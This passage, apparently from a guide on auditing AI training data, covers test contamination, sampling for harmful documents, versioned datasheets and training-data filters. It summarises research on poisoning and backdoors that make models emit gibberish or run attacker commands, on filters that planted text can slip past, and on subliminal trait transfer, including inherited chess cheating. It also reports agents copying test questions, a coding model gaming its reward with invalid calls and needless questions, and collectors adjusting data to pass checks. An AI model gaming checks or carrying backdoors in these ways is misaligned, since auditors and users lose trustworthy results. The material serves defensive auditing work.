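Elazar and colleagues instead counted a test example as contaminated if a single document contained all its input fields, such as both sentences in a sentence-comparison task. Of 82 test sets, 15 had at least 5% of their examples in one or more of four collections. RedPajama contained every example from COPA, a test of reasoning about cause and effect. A match on the inputs doesn't prove that the document also had the answers, and this measure misses paraphrases too.

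An auditor can look for paraphrases by finding the training documents closest in meaning to each test question. With 1,000 questions and the 20 closest documents for each, a person or a model would have 20,000 pairs to judge. To estimate how many paraphrases this misses, the auditor can plant known ones in the data. Prasad and colleagues note that contamination can also come through datasets derived from a benchmark, even without an exact match. Some agents in PostTrainBench produced such data by renaming functions in copied test questions.

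Testing the trained model is not a reliable substitute for checking the data. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) put five copies of a mathematics test and a coding test near the start of 25 billion tokens of training data. By the end of that training, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. After further training on uncontaminated data, the contaminated models again scored higher, by more than two percentage points in nearly every comparison. Testing the models between the two stages would have missed the contamination. The paper also cites earlier research in which paraphrased or translated test questions inflated scores.

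### How many documents to read

Some claims, such as "the dataset contains no malicious documents", depend on someone reading the text. Nobody can read ten million documents, so reviewers usually take a random sample. If K of the N documents are harmful, the chance that a sample of n documents misses them all is approximately

P(miss) = (1 − K ÷ N)ⁿ

If 250 of 50,000 documents are harmful, the rate is 0.5%, and a sample of 600 has a 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of containing no harmful documents. If 250 of ten million are harmful, the rate is 0.0025%, and the chance that a sample of 600 contains none rises to about 98.5%.

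To have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful document, the reviewer needs a sample of about 3N ÷ K.

| Documents in the dataset | Chance that a sample of 600 misses all 250 | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5% | 600 |
| 1 million | 86% | 12,000 |
| 10 million | 98.5% | 120,000 |
| 600 million | 99.98% | 7.2 million |

Reading 120,000 documents at one minute each would take 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every harmful document. If the reviewer recognises only half of them, the chance of missing all 250 among 50,000 documents rises from 5% to 22%.

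A clean sample therefore supports only a weak claim about a large dataset. If 600 random documents contain no harmful ones, the reviewer can be 95% confident that less than about 0.5% of the dataset is harmful. In a dataset of ten million documents, up to about 50,000 could still be harmful.

### Why 250 documents can matter

The figure of 250 comes from an experiment on poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in training data to change how a model behaves. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard runs used about 20 training tokens per parameter, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the standard amount of data. They added 100,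 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and ran each combination three times, for 72 models in total.

The poison was meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here, the behaviour was writing gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success.

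With 250 documents, the attack succeeded at every model size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. It failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. If the rest of its data were web pages as long as C4's, the model would have trained on about 600 million documents, the number in the last row of the table above.

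In fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

The study has important limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and documents full of gibberish are fairly easy to detect. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they took models with a different backdoor and continued training them on clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened.

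In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a backdoor could survive later training on clean data and make an agent run an attacker's command. In one series of runs, the command appeared on 20.0% of test prompts when poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens. With 2,500 poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens, it appeared on 1.4%, compared with none when the trigger was absent. Each figure comes from a single run, and a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. Because the total amount of data stayed the same, the number and share of poisoned documents fell together, so the results can't show which of them mattered.

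The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the behaviour and the kind of training. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 fine-tuning runs. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up nearly half the data, and backdoors worked often only at around 1,000. So 250 is not a universal minimum for an attack or a safe limit for an auditor. It may be especially misleading for the 50,000-document example, which is closer in size to a fine-tuning dataset than to the data Souly and colleagues used to train models from scratch.

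Planted text can reach training sets. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated planting text in the comment sections of web pages and followed it through a standard cleaning process. About 3.4% of pages had suitable comment sections. The planted text survived extraction on 71.9% of those pages, and 5.5% of the pages where it survived passed the filters. Multiplying these figures gives an estimate that such text could reach about 0.13% of crawled pages, or 13,000 in every ten million.

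*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that some website owners deliberately feed AI crawlers endless meaningless pages, or text and code with planted errors. The archive Common Crawl held 564 different documents from three such sources, and one had reached FineWeb, a widely used training set. A collector that browses the open web could pick up similar documents, though the ones found were not backdoors.

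### When to scan every document

Whether a sample is enough depends on whether the harm follows the share of bad documents or their number. General quality seems to follow the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the training tokens and measured how much worse the model predicted clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was approximately

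Δ = C × εᵃ

where C and a depended on the model and the stage of training. If 1% of documents are corrupt, a sample of 600 will include at least one more than 99% of the time. A sample is also enough to estimate the language mix, the share of machine-written text or the error rate of a common label.

A full scan is needed when a small, fixed number of items could cause harm and the dataset is too large for a sample to find them. By the earlier rule, an adequate sample from a dataset of N documents contains at least 3N ÷ K documents, where K is the smallest number of problem documents that would matter. A sample that large is rarely practical when checking a large web dataset for backdoors. Even one copied test question, piece of illegal material or home address may matter, so checking for these requires a full scan.

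One large server is enough to scan a large dataset for fixed patterns. Elazar and colleagues used one to analyse more than 35 terabytes of text. Reviewing the false alarms is also manageable. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of ten million documents would produce about 10,000 false alarms. If it also caught all 250 harmful documents, a reviewer would have to read about 10,250 documents, far fewer than the 120,000 needed for the random sample.

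It is harder to find a detector that recognises the poison. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language model judge on 100 poisoned examples hidden among 5,040 ordinary ones. Most configurations found none, because the poisoned examples looked like normal training data. Hu and colleagues argue that filters would need to catch nearly every poisoned document. If an attacker planted 2,500 documents, a filter would have to remove more than 90% of them to leave fewer than 250, and even that might not be safe.

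A clean scan is therefore evidence only about the kinds of document the detector can recognise. The datasheet should state what the scan looked for and what share of planted examples it caught. The operator also cannot rely on ordinary tests of the finished model. The poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained scored almost the same as clean ones on standard benchmarks, averaging 58.5% and 58.3% at the largest size.

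### What statistics cannot reach

Statistics computed from the data describe the files but not why they are present or missing. They cannot show whether the search missed certain documents or an overly strict filter removed them, or whether a test question was copied into the data by accident or on purpose.

Statistics computed from a dataset can't measure data that the collector never found. An auditor can compare the dataset with an outside reference, such as the number of people who speak each language, but this shows only that something is missing.

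If a collector has information about which statistics an auditor will compute, it can also pass the checks without improving the data. It could reword test questions until the n-gram overlap fell below the threshold, or add one character to each duplicate so that the hashes differed. This would not require any intent to deceive, because if the operator rejects datasets that fail a test, the collector may keep changing a dataset until it passes.

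Zhang and colleagues found that a small formatting change can get meaningless pages through a filter. A standard cleaning process kept only 16.4% of the meaningless pages from one kind of crawler trap, but it kept 91.9% after the researchers added a full stop to the end of each paragraph. They also tested code from a poisoning service. Although 66.5% of the samples contained made-up facts, misused functions or broken logic, 93.6% passed a public filter for training code, compared with 95.0% of real code. Both filters checked the format of a document but not whether its content was correct.

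The auditor can make this harder by keeping some tests secret and drawing the random sample only after the operator has fixed the manifest's hash. The collector should receive the results of the secret tests only after it finishes that version, because repeated feedback would let it adjust the data to them. The auditor then needs new secret tests for the next version.

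## Keeping the datasheet current while collection continues

The checks described so far apply to one fixed version of a dataset, but many collectors work in cycles. A model gathers a batch of data, the operator trains a new model on it, and the new model gathers the next batch. Yang and colleagues include this repetition in their definition of self-improvement, in which each round depends on the results of the last.

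A datasheet written once goes out of date in two ways while collection continues. The data changes, so the counts, dates and source lists become wrong. The AI system collecting the data also changes, so the same rule can start to have a different effect.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a training cycle of about five hours for Composer, the coding model in the Cursor editor. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts the users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it and deploys it. At that pace, a datasheet could be more than 30 versions out of date within a week.

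The pipeline originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Because discarded examples carried no penalty, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples. A datasheet listing the discard rule would have stayed accurate until the fix, even though the rule had begun to remove the model's likely failures as well as its accidental errors. A count of discarded examples for each cycle might have revealed the change.

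### What each version records

A versioned datasheet is a series of fixed documents, one for each cycle. Each names the data snapshot, the checkpoint that collected it, the checkpoint trained on it, and the changes since the last version. (A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training.) Two neighbouring versions might look like this:

| Entry | Version 7 | Version 8 |
|---|---|---|
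| Data snapshot | 410,000 documents, with the manifest's hash | 432,000 documents, with the manifest's hash |
| Collected by | Checkpoint 6 | Checkpoint 7 |
| Used to train | Checkpoint 7 | Checkpoint 8 |
| Documents added | 25,000 | 24,000 |
| Documents removed | 1,000 duplicates | 1,900 duplicates, 100 on request |
| Rules changed | None | Minimum length raised from 50 to 80 words |
| Last human review | Version 5 | Version 5 |

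Readers can check that the counts balance, since 410,000 + 24,000 − 2,000 = 432,000. They can also see that checkpoint 7 was trained on one snapshot and then collected new data for the next. If checkpoint 8 behaves oddly, an auditor can look for the cause in its training data, in the model that chose the new data, or in the new length rule.

The trained checkpoint doesn't exist yet when the harness freezes the snapshot, so software has to add the checkpoint's name to the datasheet later. Some cycles will produce a checkpoint that fails its tests. The datasheet should then record the failure and name the older checkpoint that will collect the next round of data, because otherwise a reader would assume the failed one collected it.

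### Reward Reports and Croissant's live datasets

The idea of updating a document as the system it describes changes predates AI collectors. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) proposed such a document for systems that keep learning after release. They argued that existing ways of documenting data suit fixed datasets and that a series of model cards would not be enough, partly because model cards don't record what designers expected or what evidence would change their minds.

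A Reward Report has six sections, covering a system's details, goals, effects on institutions and people, implementation, evaluation and maintenance. The maintenance section is the most useful for a collector's datasheet. In it, the designers state how often they will revisit the report, which events should make them revisit it sooner, and what they have changed and why. Suggested triggers include a metric moving outside a set safety threshold and a demand from an affected group with the power to require an audit.

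Gilbert and colleagues consider the changelog the main difference between their reports and other documentation, because each entry must explain a change in light of earlier reports. In a collector's datasheet, an entry such as "minimum length raised to 80 words" would therefore need a reason and an expected effect, which the collector could compare with the actual result in the next version.

They wrote example reports for four systems, including BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot designed to improve through feedback from its users. The BlenderBot report includes questions such as how often Meta will retrain the model and which outputs would make the designers take it offline. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) later used Reward Reports as an example of documentation that continues after deployment. The examples show that people can fill in the form, but they don't show that anyone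 will keep it current, and the form relies on designers to revisit their assumptions. When a new version appears every few hours, software has to write most of the changelog.

Croissant has some of the fields that a changing dataset needs. One marks a dataset as live, and another gives the metadata a version number separate from the data's. Software can therefore add the name of the trained checkpoint to the metadata without implying that the data has changed.

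The format's advice on version numbers suits a collector that retrains poorly. MLCommons recommends keeping the same version number when a live dataset only receives newer data, and leaving out the hash of any file that is still changing. An operator who followed this advice could train two checkpoints on different data under the same version number. The advice relies on the method of extracting and transforming the data usually staying stable, which it may not if a new model selects the data in every cycle.

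One of MLCommons's examples shows a way around this: a dataset of stock prices stores each day in a separate file that never changes afterwards, so every file can have a hash. A collector could store each cycle's batch the same way, and the datasheet could identify a snapshot by the hash of its manifest instead of its version number.

### Tracing an item from collection to training

Versions show which snapshot a checkpoint used, but an auditor may also need the history of a single item. AgentWorld, which records coding agents through a proxy, keeps this kind of history. Wang and colleagues built it to turn an agent's work into training data, so its items are records of the agent's own actions rather than web documents.

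In one AgentWorld setup, the coding agent Codex works on a software task by making a series of calls to a small language model. AgentWorld stores each call as a step, with its input and output. All attempts at the same task share one identifier, and each attempt also has its own. The system keeps complete failed attempts along with the successful ones, and releases a task's records for training only after the planned number of attempts has finished.

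A dashboard shows each record's source, reward, policy version (the checkpoint that produced it) and readiness for training. It also shows which records the training software has used. A reviewer can find stale or incomplete records and deal with them before training begins.

A similar history for a web document would start with the log entry for its download and end with the checkpoints trained on it. AgentWorld's "ready" label would need a clearer name in a datasheet, because it means a group of attempts is complete, not that anyone has judged the data good. Wang and colleagues measured how much the training improved the model but did not test whether the histories were complete.

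### Drift that no single cycle reveals

A list of changes since the last version can hide a slow trend. Suppose one website supplies 5% of a training set and its share grows by one percentage point with each version. If the operator gets an alert only when a source's share changes by more than two points between versions, this growth never triggers one, even though the website supplies 25% of the data after 20 versions.

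The remedy is to compare each version with a fixed baseline as well as with the version before it. With the same two-point limit, the baseline comparison would trigger the alarm in the third cycle, when the website's share reached 8%.

One measure covers all the sources at once. If source i has a share bᵢ of the baseline and pᵢ of the current version, the drift is

D = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − bᵢ|

where Σ means adding up the differences for every source. Statisticians call this the total variation distance. It is 0 if the mix is the same and 1 if the two versions have no sources in common. It also equals the smallest share of the data that the operator would have to replace to restore the original mix. In the example, the website gains 20 points and, if no other source grows, the others lose 20 between them, so D is 0.20. Between neighbouring versions it is only 0.01.

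A threshold for D has to be high enough that chance variation rarely exceeds it. If a collector draws 1,000 documents at random from ten equally common sources, D will average about 0.04 even though nothing has changed. With 100,000 documents, the average falls to about 0.004. Real variation is usually larger, because a collector that finds one useful page on a website often takes many others from the same site. The operator can measure this variation by running the collector several times with the same checkpoint and instructions, then set the threshold above nearly all of the resulting values.

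The threshold also has to be low enough to catch changes that matter. An operator could train small models on altered mixes to find out how large a shift must be to affect their behaviour. If chance alone often produces shifts of that size, the operator should combine several cycles before comparing them with the baseline.

Legitimate changes will eventually make the baseline outdated, and the alarm would then go off in every cycle. The operator should replace the baseline only after a person has reviewed the difference, and the collector should not be able to replace it. The datasheet should also keep showing the change since the first version, because a reviewer could approve ten small shifts without noticing their total.

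D can miss important changes. A rare language could disappear from the dataset while D rose by less than 0.01, and a website could replace its articles with machine-written text without changing its share of the dataset. The operator should calculate D separately for languages and for human-written and machine-written text, and set individual limits for small groups that matter. Even then, adding 250 poisoned documents to ten million would raise D by only about 0.000025, so drift measurements can't replace a full scan.

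### Regenerating the datasheet from the log

The easiest way to update a datasheet is to give a language model the last version and ask it to revise the text. Small losses can build up if the model does this every cycle. If each rewrite loses 2% of the facts and never restores any, the share left after n rewrites is

0.98ⁿ

which comes to about 36% after 50 rewrites. With five-hour cycles, that would take less than 11 days.

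The best measurements of this kind of loss come from a related editing task. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on editing real documents from 52 professional fields. A model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge the files back together. A perfect model would recover the original document, so any difference counted as damage.

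After 20 edits, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preserved 80.9% of the content on average, and GPT 5.4 preserved 71.5%. In a longer test, GPT 5.4 preserved about 66% after 50 edits and 59% after 100, so the example with a constant 2% loss overstates the measured loss. Splitting and merging whole documents is also harder than updating a few fields, and newer models probably do better. In Laban and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's models improved from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months.

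Roughly 80% of the damage came from occasional large failures, in which an edit and its reversal lost at least ten percentage points. A datasheet could therefore go through many updates almost intact and then lose much of its content in one cycle. The strongest models also tended to corrupt content rather than delete it, which makes the damage harder to notice.

An operator can't rule out the problem by testing a single update. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but after 20 edits GPT 5 had fallen to 48% and Kimi K2.5 to 64%. Longer documents also degraded more. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 preserved 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 60% of those of about 10,000 tokens. So a datasheet whose changelog grows with every cycle would become harder to rewrite safely.

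In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that kept notes on how to do its tasks, all of which a language model rewrote after each step. In an extreme case, one rewrite cut the notes from 18,282 tokens to 122, and the agent's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved with no notes. To prevent such losses, the researchers stored the notes as separate numbered items. The model proposed small additions or corrections, and ordinary software merged them.

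Software can keep a datasheet current with little rewriting. In every cycle, it can regenerate the logged and measured fields from the run log and the files, so an error in one version's text doesn't carry over to the next. It should copy entries that need judgment forward exactly, because a model rewriting them each cycle might change the wording, or even the conclusion, when nothing in the data has changed. It should also record when someone last reviewed each of these entries. The model should propose a replacement only when the evidence behind an entry changes, and the earlier text should remain in the older version.

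### When the loop should wait for a person

A person can't review a new datasheet every five hours indefinitely, so the operator has to decide in advance which changes need attention. Some should stop the whole loop, and others only require holding back part of the data while collection continues. The rules below are suggestions based on the problems described so far, and no study has tested them as a set.

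| Change | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The manifest contains items without a log entry | Stop training | Data may be arriving by a route that the harness doesn't record |
| Someone changes the collector's permissions, instructions or logging | Stop before the next collection | The last approval covered a different setup |
| A source has personal data or a licence that nobody has approved | Hold the source | The operator has to answer the legal questions |
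| A scan confirms a test question or a known malicious pattern | Hold the batch | A small number of items can do harm |
| Drift from the baseline exceeds the threshold | Hold the batch | The datasheet's description of the data may no longer be right |
| One rule suddenly rejects far more items | Hold the batch | The model may be exploiting the rule |
| Approved sources supply more data, with little drift | Continue | Software can record the change |

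Composer offers some evidence for monitoring rates as well as individual items. At one point, the model learned to avoid risky edits by asking users clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Each question could look reasonable by itself, but Jackson and colleagues noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. They write that the rate of edits would otherwise have fallen steeply.

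Each stop costs time. If a cycle normally takes c hours, a fraction r of cycles stop for review, and each review takes w hours including the wait for a reviewer, the average cycle takes

c + r × w

hours. For a five-hour cycle with a ten-hour review, stopping one cycle in ten raises the average to six hours and cuts the number of cycles in a week from about 34 to 28. Reviewing every cycle would leave only about 11.

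False alarms can account for much of that delay. If each of ten independent alarms goes off by mistake in 1% of cycles, at least one will go off by mistake in about 9.6% of cycles. That would mean roughly three unnecessary reviews a week, and reviewers who see that many may start approving them without much thought. An operator who adds an alarm may therefore have to raise the threshold on the others.

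Holding a batch lets training continue on the data already approved, but the delay can make the batch less useful. Jackson and colleagues want Composer to train on data from its current version, because older data makes training harder and increases the risk of pushing a behaviour too far. The delay mainly matters for records of a model's own behaviour, since other data, such as a web page about chemistry, loses little value in ten hours.

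The public version of a datasheet can change less often than the internal one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers of general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of their training content. If further training makes the summary out of date, they must update it every six months, or sooner if the new data requires a significant change. A five-hour loop would run almost 900 times in six months. The public summary could cover all of those cycles together, but an auditor would still need the separate versions to find out when a problem began.

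### Deletions and corrections after training

Removing a document from a dataset doesn't remove its influence from models that have already trained on it. Suppose a page with someone's home address enters the dataset in version 8 and the operator deletes it in version 12. Checkpoints 8 to 11 have trained on the page. If checkpoint 12 starts from checkpoint 11's weights, it may still be able to reproduce the address.

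Training checkpoint 12 from scratch on the corrected data would remove the direct effect. An indirect effect could remain, because checkpoints 8 to 11 selected the new data for versions 9 to 12. This hardly matters if the deleted item was a home address, but if it was a poisoned document that changed how the model selected data, the operator might have to return to checkpoint 7 and repeat the later cycles. That would take about a day for a problem found after five cycles, but would rarely be practical after a year, when the loop could have run more than 1,700 times.

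Before training Apertus, an open language model from Switzerland, its developers removed pages from the training data if the website had opted out of AI training, including pages collected before the opt-out, according to EPFL's *Apertus*, an announcement from one of the universities involved. For deletion requests that arrive after training, they planned to filter the model's output instead. The model's use policy, as quoted in the forum thread *Apertus*, promises a regularly updated file of hash values for this purpose and advises users to download it every six months. According to one copy of the model card, *Apertus 70B 2509*, no filter is available yet.

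An output filter leaves the model's weights unchanged and works only if the person running the model installs it. A filter that matches hashes also misses near-copies. The risk is greater in a collection loop, because an unfiltered checkpoint could return the address to the dataset by writing it into new training examples.

For each deletion, the datasheet should name the first snapshot without the item, the first checkpoint trained without it, any checkpoints still in use that did train on it, and any output filter. The collector might find the same page again on another site, so the harness needs to check each new batch against a list of deleted items and search for near-copies.

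If a lawyer finds that the collector misread a source's licence in version 3, the operator should leave version 3's datasheet as it was and attach a dated correction to it and to every later version that used the source. Overwriting the old entry would hide what the operator believed when it trained the model. Personal information is an exception, because keeping it in an old datasheet would defeat the purpose of deleting it. The operator can replace it with a random identifier and the reason for removal. A hash is not always safe, since anyone could recover a phone number from its hash by trying every possible number.

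## Which fields matter most for a safety audit

A collector that retrains often can produce hundreds of datasheets a year, and a safety auditor has time to check only part of each. The most important fields are those whose errors could hide serious harm. An auditor can find them by listing what can go wrong in training data and identifying the entry that would reveal each problem.

### From hazards to fields

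| Hazard | Field that would reveal it | Kind of field | Recoverable later if never recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions in the training set | Overlap with each test set | Measured | Yes, from the files |
| Planted documents | Source and retrieval time of every item | Logged | Rarely |
| Hazardous knowledge | Filter rules and the number of items each one rejected | Logged | Only with a fixed pool or stored rejects |
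| Personal data | Number and type of matches; legal basis for keeping them | Measured; operator | Matches, yes; legal basis, often not |
| Traits passed on through model-written text | Generating model, version and prompts | Logged | No |
| Material about the model's own evaluation or oversight | Number of such documents and what they describe | Measured, then judged | Yes, from the files |

Test questions in training data are most dangerous when they come from a safety test, because a model trained on the answers could pass without behaving safely. Software can measure the overlap between the data and the test as long as the files exist. But only a log of the files the collector opened would show whether it read the test and wrote new examples to suit it, as some agents in PostTrainBench did.

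For planted documents, the source field matters most after someone finds the first one. In the largest poisoning experiment, backdoors worked with about 250 documents, so finding one suggests there may be many more. If a reviewer finds a poisoned page in a dataset of ten million documents, the manifest might show that the same website supplied 3,000 others. Reading those would take 50 hours at one minute each. Without the source field, the reviewer would have to search all ten million again for documents that may share no obvious pattern.

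A datasheet needs one entry for how much personal data was collected and another for why the operator believed it was entitled to keep that data. Software can count phone numbers or home addresses long after collection, but it can't reconstruct the operator's reasons for keeping them.

### Subliminal learning and the generating model

Text written by a model can pass on that model's traits even if the text never mentions them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect and named it subliminal learning.

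1. A "teacher" model with a trait, such as a love of owls, continued lists of numbers.
2. Software discarded any answer in the wrong format or with anything in it besides numbers, which removed 23% to 38% of them.
3. A "student", usually a fresh copy of the same base model, trained on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. The researchers asked the student about its favourite animal.

Student models often shared the teacher model's preference, although they had trained only on numbers the teacher wrote. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or reasoning instead. It generally did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models.

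In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. But this fell to 12.9% when they removed the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that the student had trained with.

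Some researchers argue that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. The effect was weak when the add-on was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. If they are right, the effect matters less for developers who train all of a model's weights.

Later results count against that conclusion. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect in a model with 160 million parameters when they trained all of its weights. They also found a much weaker effect between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. When a student trained on numbers from a copy of itself, its preference ended up stronger than any control student's in 97% of runs, with a median gain in those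 runs of 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, this happened in 19% of runs, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

The risk is therefore greatest when a model trains on output from itself or a closely related model, as is usual in a self-improvement loop. If the datasheet describes the data only as "synthetic data", an auditor cannot tell whether this happened.

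Traits more serious than animal preferences can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a teacher to cheat at chess by tampering with the game's files, then trained students on number sequences from that teacher. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the trait. In another test, the teacher had a backdoor that made it answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names.

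In both of these tests, the student trained at each step on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which contain more information than the one token the teacher chose. But text alone was enough to pass on a skill. A teacher trained to count letters answered 11,000 unrelated questions, and a student trained on those answers improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%. A datasheet should therefore record whether the training used text or probabilities, since an ordinary manifest of documents would omit the probabilities.

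Reading the text doesn't reveal whether it will pass on a preference from the model that wrote it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a teacher model with a favourite animal paraphrase existing text, and kept only the faithful paraphrases. Training a student model on them raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference passed on even when the text contradicted it. Many developers use models to rewrite web pages, so this experiment is closer to normal practice than training on lists of numbers.

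In some cases, the signal may be purely statistical. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random, keeping only how often the teacher used each number. In the 160-million-parameter models, 40% to 92% of the effect remained, compared with only 5% to 36% in a second family of models. An auditor could look for unusual frequencies, but would need to know which model generated the data to compare them with output from the unmodified version.

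The record also has to cover the generators before the latest one. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built three chains of ten models, each trained only on numbers from the one before. A preference for owls appeared in 55.6% of the first student's answers and still in 21.1% of the tenth's, while the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. Vo and colleagues chose the teachers for two of the three chains because most of those models' output passed the number filter, so the rates may not be typical.

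Testing the final model is not a safe alternative to keeping this record. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation student models stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed a shift towards the teacher.

The harness should record the exact model version behind each machine-written item, its base model, the system prompt and the request. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that prompts can affect which traits pass from the model that wrote the data to a model trained on it. If the collector uses a commercial service, the harness should store the version that the service reports, since a name such as "latest" can refer to different models in different weeks. A detector might later identify an item as machine-written, but it can't recover the model version or a hidden prompt from the text.

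### Filtering hazardous knowledge

A filter can keep a model from learning dangerous facts, but the finished dataset shows little about how well the filter worked. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that such filters matter. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. As a precaution, they tested the models on knowledge that is related to such threats but harmless in itself.

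Their filter had up to two stages. First, a language model extracted a list of key terms from about 24,000 biology papers, and software flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. In the second stage, a small classifier selected which flagged documents to remove. The strong version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training.

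The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects and much worse on the biology questions. Even after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of text covering the missing material, they had not caught up with the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards, added after a model's main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

Filtering dangerous information out of the training data did not stop the models from using it when someone put it in the prompt. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attack that combined such prompts with further training.

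The reject counts show why "we filtered hazardous biology" is too vague for a datasheet. In the final stage of training, the word list flagged 9.36% of documents, but the classifier would have cleared about 47% of those, leaving 4.96% to be removed. The same description fits both filters, even though the word list alone removes nearly twice as much as the word list with the classifier. An auditor needs the word list, the classifier's version and threshold, and the number of documents that each stage flagged and removed.

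More recent work gives a reason to also record the unit that the filter removes. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared removing whole documents with removing single tokens, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. With token filtering, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

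One token-filtering method leaves the filtered tokens in the file and makes the training software ignore them when it updates the model, so the dataset's files and hashes would be the same with or without the filter. An auditor who searched the files would find medical text that the model never learned to predict, and could wrongly conclude that nobody had filtered it. The datasheet has to include the token filter as well as the document filter, even though the token filter runs during training.

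Filtering has not always worked. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research in which a filter had little effect on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and adds that precise comparisons are difficult because model cards often omit how much data the developers filtered. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions whether the missing information fully explains why the models in *Deep Ignorance* were slow to relearn. These doubts make the filtering record more important, because a reader can't assume that a filter worked just because the developer used one.

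O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering without saying precisely what they removed, how much, or how they tested the result. The practice continues in *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), which lists duplicates, personal data and sexual content in its account of pretraining filters but gives no counts.

### Text about AI behaviour and oversight

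Training data can also affect how a model behaves towards the people who supervise it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, varying only the training text about AI systems. They then gave each version scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving a supervisor.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
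|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% extra text on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% extra text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

These figures are for models before any training as assistants. After that training, the model trained on extra text about misaligned AI chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary web text. A high count of alarming documents therefore doesn't prove that a dataset is dangerous, and removing them all may not be the best remedy. The datasheet should record how many documents discuss AI behaviour and whether they mostly describe good or bad conduct.

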